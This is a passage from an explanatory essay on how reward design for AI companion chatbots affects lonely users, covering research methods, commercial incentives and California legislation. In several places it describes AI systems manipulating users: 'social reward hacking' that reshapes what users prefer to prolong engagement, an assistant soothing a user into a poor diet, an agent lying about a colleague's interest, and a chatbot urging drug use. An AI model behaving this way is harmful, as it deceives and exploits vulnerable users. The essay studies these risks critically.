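| Benefit from the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

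A company that collected ratings only at the end of the chat would have found the two chatbots equally good. This is the strongest experimental result for any design in this section, because real people made the decisions and the researchers knew what each person had been told to look for. The effect on sycophancy was much smaller. On a separate benchmark, where lower scores are better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate feedback and 0.667 after training on hindsight.

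Applying the method to loneliness would be much harder because the simulator would have to predict whether a companion's suggestion tonight leads to a friendship in three months. A shopper, by contrast, can find out at once whether a television has 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues warn that simple simulations may not handle long processes with many stages. *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls for a large record of how people's beliefs, goals and actions lead to emotional outcomes over time, which is roughly the data such a simulator would need.

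Feedback given in hindsight can also leave out lost opportunities, as can answers to a delayed question about regret. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information before giving their second rating. But in training, the method compares pairs of conversations. If the simulator played out one month of comfort and one of connection, the judge could compare them to identify what the user had lost through comfort.

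The method also takes the user's underlying preferences as fixed, so it would not penalise an agent for teaching her to want fewer friends.

### Removing the incentive to change the user

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) start from the idea that it is too risky to give an agent any incentive to control some things. They call a part of the world delicate if designers can't easily say what it should be and deliberate influence could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

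Their method scores each action as if the delicate part had followed the course it would have taken under some default action. If Z is the delicate part and ā the default action, the agent chooses the action a that maximises

U(a, Z under ā),

where U is the total reward. The action can still earn reward by every route that does not pass through Z.

In one small example, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river to collect the 10. The new objective scores the short route as though the person were still there, so the agent takes the long route. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent will take the short route, because it can respond to such changes even though it has no incentive to cause them.

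Removing the incentive makes the agent safe only if its ordinary behaviour does no harm by accident, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. They tested the new objective on a simulated content feed whose users became more interested in whatever topics they saw. It slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy but did not stop it, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift.

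Loneliness fails the stability test in the five-day model. If the developer treats her loneliness from tomorrow onwards as delicate, an agent rewarded for minutes no longer gains from making her lonelier. But comfort still brings 6L more minutes tonight, so the agent comforts her every evening as before. An agent rewarded for well-being gets worse, because it can no longer earn anything from improving her later mornings. Only tonight's relief still earns reward, so it also comforts her every evening.

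An agent meant to reduce loneliness has to influence loneliness, but it might not need to influence how much company a person wants. Suppose a user wants company at a level of 9 and has it at a level of 3, a gap of 6. The agent could shrink the gap to 2 either by raising what she has to 7 or by lowering what she wants to 5. If the developer treats her wishes as delicate and holds them at 9 for scoring, the first change still leaves a gap of 2, but the second leaves a gap of 6, so the agent gains nothing by talking her out of wanting company.

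If a man has given up on people and would still want little company under the default action, the agent earns little by helping him find friends, even if he would be glad of them once he had them. The calculation also depends on how much he wants company, which the developer can observe only partly. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the effects this calculation relies on, so the developer needs a simulator or extra assumptions.

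Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, allow influence but penalise too much of it. They train a model on past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences. They then compare those changes with "safe shifts", changes that the designers are willing to trust. One candidate is how preferences would develop if the recommender chose at random. The distance from a safe shift adds up, over everything the user chooses,

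(value she now places on it) − (value she would have placed on it after the safe shift).

In their simulations, a recommender trained for long-term engagement pushed users' preferences towards one spot, and a short-sighted one did so less. On the researchers' measure, the long-term recommender scored 35% worse than the short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than a recommender with the penalty. The penalised recommender still generated engagement. The simulated users' preferences followed a rule from earlier research.

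With a companion, the penalty would increase as the user grew more attached. If she now values an evening's chat at 8 and would otherwise have valued it at 5, each chat adds 3 to the distance. If the agent also persuaded her to join a choir, which she now values at 7 and would otherwise have valued at 2, each rehearsal adds 5, so the choir incurs a larger penalty than the attachment. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues accept that a short list of safe shifts will penalise some harmless recommenders. The problem is worse for chronically lonely people, because they may withdraw further without the agent's influence, and the penalty would discourage the agent from changing that course. The developer could apply the penalty only to the value she places on the chats, which would target dependence without penalising the choir.

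### Paying for progress towards other people

A reward can also encourage contact with people directly, most simply by giving the agent a bonus for every connection action. With only two actions, as in the five-day model, this bonus is equivalent to the penalty for comfort. A bonus of 40 makes an agent that considers one day at a time connect at L = 6 (64 against 60) and comfort at L = 7 (68 against 70), as the penalty of 40 did.

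Rewarding the agent for suggesting social contact also leads it to make the suggestion whether or not it helps. Every evening, it would tell someone who has nobody to ring that she should ring a friend. Rewarding the agent only when she meets someone avoids this, but then it earns no bonus from her. If the rest of its reward depends on engagement, it goes back to comforting her. The bonus would need to cover smaller steps she can take, such as finding a local group or speaking to a neighbour.

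An agent can also push someone too soon. Suppose that a good meeting lowers a man's loneliness by 1, a bad one raises it by 0.5, and the chance of a good one is q. The average change is

0.5(1 − q) − q = 0.5 − 1.5q,

so a suggestion that he follows helps on average only if q is above a third. If he has been lonely for years and expects people to dislike him, q might be 0.2 tonight, and going out would raise his loneliness by 0.2 on average. If an evening's calm talk first raised q to 0.6, going out tomorrow would lower it by 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they show why comfort and connection are not always rivals. A bonus for each suggestion favours asking him tonight, and a strict penalty or cap on comfort could block the conversation that would have made him ready.

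Rewarding each step can lead the agent to keep the user at an intermediate stage, the problem described earlier for proxies that are real steps towards a goal. A safer design scores her progress, say 1 for having someone in mind, 2 for getting in touch, 3 for meeting and 4 for meeting again, and bases the reward only on changes in that score. If she slips from 3 to 2 and climbs back, the agent loses a point and regains it, so it can't gain by repeating the cycle.

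In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that an agent's best policy stays the same when it receives extra rewards for changes in a score assigned to each state, provided the later score is discounted at the agent's usual rate. If the main reward is lower loneliness after some months, these extra rewards give the agent earlier feedback without changing its goal. If the main reward is minutes of conversation, the agent will still do best by comforting the user, even with the extra rewards.

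| Design | What it fixes | How it can fail a lonely user | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement minus a penalty | Makes harm costly | A fixed penalty is too small for the loneliest | Conceptual proposal and worked model |
| Cap on harm | Finds the right penalty automatically | The agent spends its allowance where it gains most engagement | Conceptual framework and worked model |
| Cost for delayed effects | Lets a short-sighted agent account for later harm | Designers must know the harm in advance, and thresholds miss lost progress | Simulations, and a tooth-brushing trial that did not test the cost |
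| Feedback in hindsight | Stops rosy promises from earning reward | Needs a good forecast of months ahead, and takes preferences as fixed | Randomised study of 200 people receiving shopping advice |
| Path-specific objective | Removes the incentive to change what she wants | Side effects continue, and low hopes stay low | Simulated content feed |
| Penalty for preference shifts | Discourages dependence on the agent | Also penalises new interests and friendships | Simulated recommender users |
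| Reward for progress towards people | Makes connection pay sooner | She may have nobody to contact, or not be ready | Worked examples |

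## Who should decide what the agent is rewarded for?

Someone has to choose the size of a penalty for harm, the number of comfort days under a cap, and which changes in a person's wishes count as safe. Each choice is a value judgment, even if it looks technical, because it sets how much an evening's relief counts relative to a friendship months later. The user has a claim to make these choices because it is her life, and the developer has one because its staff can compare thousands of users. If neither chooses, the agent will probably be rewarded for whatever brings the company revenue, unless a legislature intervenes.

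### Letting the user decide

An adult who spends the evening being comforted by a chatbot harms nobody else, and most people would resent a television that switched itself off for their own good. Some users also have no better option. For example, a nightly suggestion to phone a friend does little for a housebound 84-year-old man whose friends have died.

Even critics of companion apps accept part of this case. Muldoon and Parke acknowledge that the apps may offer cheap, accessible support, and that many favourable reviews praise them for being steady, non-judgemental and available at any hour. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) cites research suggesting that feeling supported by a companion can help prevent suicide.

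A user loses more by turning to the agent for comfort if she could have found human company instead. The woman in the new city might pass up her colleague's invitation, but nobody has invited the housebound man anywhere. The argument for letting people choose comfort is therefore most convincing for those who can't find human company. But a chronically lonely person who says "I have nobody" may be describing their life accurately, or the loneliness may be distorting how they see it.

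Deferring to the user also assumes that the agent does not change what she wants. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard those instructions and order fast food. The assistant must either break the arrangement she made or override her current request.

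In a second version of the story, the assistant is trained with rewards for Alice's future satisfaction. It learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than urging her to eat well. She ends up with a poor diet and is truly content with it, though she would have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request. An agent could talk a lonely user out of wanting friends in the same way.

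Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues call the wider problem socioaffective alignment, which means making an AI system serve human goals while accounting for how the system and its user influence each other. They worry about "social reward hacking", in which an AI system uses social and relational cues to shape what a person prefers and perceives. This raises a short-term reward, such as longer conversations, more personal disclosures or better ratings, at the expense of the person's long-term psychological well-being.

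Training relies on the user's preferences to set the agent's goal and on her perceptions to judge whether the agent is meeting it. A close relationship with the agent can distort both. If she grows fond of it, she may want more of its company and also rate a mediocre reply highly, so her ratings can't serve as an independent check on her preferences.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues begin with a blogger who unintentionally fell in love with a chatbot and compared the experience to being hacked. They suspect that social reward hacking is most worrying when nobody intends it, because people can learn to recognise a scammer but may not notice an effect that emerges over months. Their paper reports no experiment. In a four-week trial that Kirk later led, people grew sadder about parting from a friendly chatbot while enjoying it less, which gives the argument some support.

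### Which of her wishes should count?

If a person's wishes change, a developer who wants to serve that person has to choose which wishes to follow. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for making this choice and find a flaw in each. The table applies the rules to a lonely user.

| Whose judgement scores the agent | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Hers, moment by moment | The agent gains by making her easier to please |
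| Hers at the end | The agent gains in the same way, and her early objections count for nothing |
| Hers on the first day | She cannot change her mind |
| The one she would have had without the agent | Someone who was withdrawing gets no help to want more |
| Hers, moment by moment, but the agent may not alter her wishes | The agent may be able to do almost nothing |
| Hers tonight, ignoring the future | The agent comforts her every night |
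| One that the designers consider correct | Other people have chosen her values |
| Every one that she might come to hold | Only inaction may satisfy them all |

The third rule can make people miserable, although it sounds safest. Carroll and colleagues borrow a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would keep him writing. Likewise, a shy woman might set out to become sociable and then discover that she prefers two friends and quiet evenings, while her agent keeps sending her to parties. Asking her again from time to time doesn't fully solve the problem, because if the agent has already changed what she wants, she will report the new wishes.

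The last rule is the one that Carroll and colleagues add as a cautious alternative. They call a policy unambiguously desirable if, for every set of wishes θ that the person could come to have,

value of the policy under θ ≥ value of having no agent under θ.

Among the policies that pass, the developer picks one that cannot be improved for one set of wishes without making it worse for another. Suppose the woman could end the year either still wanting friends or preferring the agent's company, and that only constant comfort would bring about the second. These invented scores show how each version of her would judge the year:

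| Policy | If she still wants friends | If she prefers the agent |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0 | 0 |
| Comfort every night | −5 | 8 |
| Connection every night | 6 | −2 |
| Mostly connection, with comfort on bad nights | 3 | 1 |

Constant connection scores highest by her first-day wishes, while constant comfort scores highest by her final wishes because being comforted leads her to approve of it. The cautious rule excludes both, since each leaves one version of her worse off than having no agent, and selects the mixture. If the mixture's second score were −1 instead of 1, having no agent would be the only acceptable policy. Carroll and colleagues accept that this will happen in many settings, and suggest that developers then ask whether to build the system at all.

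No formula can identify which changes in what a person wants are legitimate. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe influence that seems sinister in one story and welcome in another. An agent that leads a recluse to love company could have the same scores as one that leads a sociable woman to love the agent.

They remain cautiously hopeful, because people manage to help friends whose wishes are changing, even without a theory of how to do it. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because a good friend can use judgement about a particular person and, unlike an agent rewarded for engagement, is not usually paid by the length of the conversation.

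### Letting the designer decide

A developer who sets a measure of well-being in advance avoids rewarding the agent for satisfying wishes it helped create, but Lehman warns that this approach invites paternalism and manipulation. The agent may act on what helps people on average and be wrong about this person. Even if it is right about what would help her, it may act in a way that weakens her ability to run her own life. For instance, an agent rewarded only for lower loneliness could exaggerate how much the colleague wants to see her. If the evening goes well, her score improves and the agent is rewarded despite the lie.

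Choosing the measure involves a judgement about how people should live. Lehman notes that psychologists, philosophers and health researchers disagree about what flourishing is. He mentions the Ryff Scale, which divides well-being into self-acceptance, positive relations with others, autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, purpose in life and personal growth. A man who sees nobody and is content with his AI companion might do well on a loneliness questionnaire and badly on positive relations with others. An agent rewarded for his loneliness score would leave him as he is, while one rewarded for his relations with others would try to get him to meet people. Researchers can tell a developer how reliable each scale is, but not which result the man ought to want.

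Lehman draws on the psychoanalyst Erich Fromm's account of love, in which readiness to act on someone's behalf can turn into paternalism unless it comes with respect. Respect here means wanting the person to grow in their own way and not to serve one's own purposes. Lehman would also rather have systems such as social media help lonely people connect with one another than offer them an AI companion. That might suit the housebound man too, who could talk to someone his own age from home. The operator of such a service would still have to choose what to reward the system for, and rewarding minutes of use could leave people browsing profiles indefinitely.

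Anderson and colleagues try to keep a well-being goal while leaving the choice with the user. They want providers to offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that developers train and test for long-term well-being. The user picks a role for the system: a concierge does what she asks, a collaborator thinks a problem through with her, and a coach challenges her. When the system disagrees, it gives a short reason based on the evidence or her stated goals. She can overrule it, change the goal or switch modes.

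This could work rather well for the woman in the new city. If she said in March that she wanted a few friends by the summer, a coach could remind her of it in May and ask about the colleague's invitation. The agent would be appealing to her own plan, not a designer's idea of a good life. Anderson and colleagues also want the system to watch for patterns across conversations, such as repeated requests for reassurance or growing dependence on it for ordinary decisions. It would slow down, name the pattern and ask whether she wants a different mode before making stronger suggestions. A gradual approach is also practical, because heavy-handed guidance can make people resist it or give up on the system.

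### Would a lonely person opt in?

Someone who feels wretched late at night is unlikely to choose a coach over a sympathetic listener. She would probably choose better in the morning, or on the day she signs up. But she keeps the right to overrule the agent, and she will most want to use that right at night.

Whether the well-being mode stays off after she overrules it matters a great deal. Suppose there is a 10% chance each evening that she turns it off. If it stays off until she turns it back on, and she never does, the chance that it is still running after 30 evenings is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If it comes back on each morning, it runs on 27 evenings out of 30 on average. She has the same right to overrule it in both cases, so the difference comes from the default. Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in does not remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and the wording of menus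 still steer people, and they recommend auditing those design choices.

She could also ask in advance that any change take effect only the next day, much as Alice asked her assistant to refuse later requests. The delay would give her judgement in the morning priority over her judgement at night. A one-day delay is easy to defend because she can still leave the mode the next day, but a year's delay would trap her in a plan she might have good reason to abandon.

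People who never choose the well-being mode are a harder problem. Those who opt in are probably already trying to change something, so the mode would look more effective than it would be for everyone else. The company could also advertise the mode while most lonely users stayed with an agent trained on engagement. That agent would be a poor source of advice about the choice, because if the well-being mode leads to shorter chats, rewarding the agent for minutes of chat favours replies that discourage the user from switching. The invitation to switch should therefore come from outside the conversation.

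Developers could also undermine the mode by counting every overruled suggestion as a failure during training. The coach would then learn to avoid suggestions that people might reject, and would end up much like the agreeable listener it was meant to replace.

Anderson and colleagues do not ask providers to change the default for general assistants, since most people want a coding or search tool to do what they tell it. The case for changing the default is stronger for products sold to lonely people as companions. Users of such an app could still opt in to constant comfort, but the company would have to explain what they were giving up.

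### What companies earn money from

Where nobody makes a deliberate choice, commercial pressure tends to make it. Muldoon and Parke call the result "cruel companionship". They adapt the term from the cultural theorist Lauren Berlant, who wrote of "cruel optimism", an attachment to something that promises happiness but stands in its way. At the centre of their argument is what they call the engagement–wellbeing paradox: a developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness that its product claims to relieve. They describe three ways in which this happens:

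- Constant affirmation makes users emotionally invested, until some of them rely on the app to manage their feelings.
- Power lies on one side. Only the user can be hurt, while the company can alter the companion's personality or its prices without her consent.
- The companion can replace people, so users stop practising the skills that friendship needs.

Evidence for the last of these is mixed, as the displacement trials showed, and Muldoon and Parke accept that the dynamics do not affect every user. The imbalance of power is harder to dispute. In early 2023, the company Luka briefly removed erotic role-play from its Replika companions. Some users were so distraught that moderators of Replika forums on Reddit felt they had to post suicide-prevention information.

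That episode weakens the argument from user choice, because people who pick a companion can't choose its reward or prevent the companion from changing. It also complicates reform. If a company replaced an engagement reward with a well-being reward overnight, it might do some good on average, but a devoted user could experience the change as the loss of a friend. The company would need to make the change gradually and warn users about it.

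The company's incentive depends on how it makes money. Muldoon and Parke cite an estimate by the investment firm Ark Invest that companion apps earn about $0.03 for each hour of use, through subscriptions, and that advertising could multiply this by five. A user who chats for an hour a day would then bring in about $55 a year instead of $11. The change in incentive may matter more than the extra revenue. Under a flat subscription, the company earns nothing from an extra hour of use and spends more on computing, so it benefits from renewals. With advertising, it earns more from every extra hour. A change in pricing could therefore change which kind of engagement the agent learns to pursue.

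Some companies also sell extras, which rewards them more directly for users' attachment. Muldoon and Parke describe companions that sent unrequested voice messages with a note about how intimate it felt to send one. Users had to pay to unlock the messages.

Developers can reply that a product must please people to survive, and that users who feel better may recommend it to others. Muldoon and Parke agree that commercial and personal interests overlap to some extent, but argue that they diverge once deeper attachment raises revenue at the user's expense. None of the charging methods they describe pays the company for a user who has found friends and left. If the customer were instead a health service that paid for lower loneliness scores six months later, the company would have a financial reason to use a well-being reward, but also to sign up people who were about to recover anyway.

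Muldoon and Parke would probably still object, because they see loneliness as a collective problem. They argue that AI companions fill a gap left by declining public spending on mental health services and community life, and encourage people to seek as consumers what societies have failed to provide. Training an agent well cannot resolve that objection, but the agent could still be worth having for someone who is lonely while that support is lacking.

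### What companies say they want

Advertising reveals little about what a company rewards its agent for. Muldoon and Parke report that Replika's slogan is "the AI companion who cares" and Nomi's is "an AI Companion with Memory and a Soul". They also criticise Luka for aiming its marketing at lonely men and at people who suffered childhood trauma. A slogan describes the relationship the company hopes to sell, and it would fit an agent trained on almost any reward.

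Executives' remarks are also hard to interpret. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues quote Replika's chief executive on a companion that is always there and never criticises: "how can you not fall in love with that?" They take it as a sign that some developers may not treat social reward hacking as a priority. But taken alone, the remark could be a sales pitch, a design goal or an observation about people.

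Technical papers like those from Meta and Chai are much more informative, because they identify the signals used to calculate the reward. Anderson and colleagues want providers to routinely state whether each mode is designed for engagement, immediate satisfaction or longer-term outcomes, and to publish summaries of how each new version behaves, so that auditors can compare the product with the claim.

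The disclosure would have to be specific, because "optimised for your well-being" could refer to a loneliness questionnaire after three months or to a smile at the end of the chat. The company would have to say which signal it uses, when it collects it, and how much weight that signal has relative to engagement.

### What California requires

Lawmakers can regulate a companion chatbot's training goal, its behaviour, or what its operator tells people. California has passed two laws on these chatbots since 2025, and an early draft of the first came closest to addressing engagement.

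The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) analyses the July 2025 draft of the bill. The draft would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates" and from giving users rewards at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. These rewards are unrelated to the agent's reward function. The draft would also have required regular audits by an independent third party.

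The committee's staff traced flattery to reinforcement learning that favours pleasant short-term interactions over long-term well-being. Their analysis quotes a chatbot, from the experiments by Williams and colleagues, urging a man called Pedro to take methamphetamine to get through his working week. Trade groups, including TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, opposed the bill.

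By September the emphasis had shifted. The California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), which analyses the 4 September version, still presents the bill as a response to emotional manipulation. But it first lists a duty to disclose that the chatbot is artificial, whereas the July analysis listed engagement-maximising strategies first.

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), contains neither the engagement clause nor the independent audits. The governor approved it in October 2025. It covers AI systems that give human-like replies, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. Operators must:

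- tell users that the companion is artificial, if a reasonable person might otherwise think it human;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services;
- warn that companions may not suit some minors;
- report each year, from July 2027, on crisis referrals and on their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts.

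For users known to be minors, the law also requires a break reminder every three hours and measures against sexual content. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

An operator could meet all of these duties while training its agent to maximise the minutes users spend with it. The woman in the new city might spend a year with such an agent, end it lonelier, and have no claim under this law, although the law does not rule out other legal claims. Even the reminders for minors would often come too late. According to the committee's analysis, average use of Character.AI was around two hours a day, so an average user would finish for the day before the first reminder was due.

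The discarded clause would have gone further, but it concerned what a companion encourages rather than the reward its developer chose. A chatbot that begged users to stay would have broken the rule, but an agent that had learned from an engagement reward to be warm and attentive every evening might not have, since it may never have encouraged anyone to do anything. The wording could also have covered good behaviour, such as asking a suicidal user to check in again the next morning. Still, a court might have decided that "reasonable steps" included not training on a reward known to produce clinginess.

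California returned to the subject in September 2026 with SB 1119, or Adam's Law. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that lawmakers named it after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him information about methods. OpenAI publicly supported the bill.

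Adam's Law replaces the earlier law's rules on minors with much stricter ones, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* (2026). Operators that admit children must assess the risks before they release a new or substantially changed companion. By default, a child's companion may not send push notifications or, with some exceptions from the age of 16, keep a lasting memory of conversations. It must also limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Only a parent or guardian can change these settings.

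Such limits work whatever the agent's reward is, which makes them easier to enforce, but they don't change what the agent tries to do. If the one-hour limit applied to the woman in the five-day model, constant comfort would earn 300 minutes instead of 340. Constant connection would still earn 88, so the agent would keep comforting her. Turning off memory might do more, since an agent that forgets each conversation has less information it can use to keep a particular person talking. But it would also be less able to remind her of the friends she had hoped to make.

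The law could affect adults too. An operator that doesn't want to check ages may instead give every user the protections for children. It must then keep the default limits on each account until it actually knows the user is an adult. Some lonely adults may therefore have a two-hour limit that legislators designed for 14-year-olds.

| Measure | Training goal | Behaviour and product limits | Disclosure |
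|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, July 2025 draft (not enacted in this form) | Indirectly at most, through "reasonable steps" | No encouragement of more use, and a suicide protocol | Regular notices and published audit summaries |
| SB 243, signed October 2025 | Not covered | Suicide protocol, plus duties towards minors that Adam's Law replaces | Notice that the chatbot is artificial, and annual reports |
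| Adam's Law, signed September 2026 | Possibly, if risk assessments examine it | Limits on children's hours, notifications and memory, and a crisis protocol | Notices to children during long sessions |

A law that directly regulated the training goal would be difficult to write. If it banned rewarding minutes of use, a developer could reward the chance that a user sends two more messages, which is nearly the same thing. If it required a particular well-being measure, legislators would be making Lehman's contested choice for everyone, including the man who is content with his companion. Inspectors could not check compliance by chatting with the product, because many different rewards can produce the same behaviour, as Chu and colleagues found. They would need the company's training records. The auditors in the July draft might have asked for those records, since they would have had to judge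 whether an operator was taking reasonable steps against engagement-seeking.
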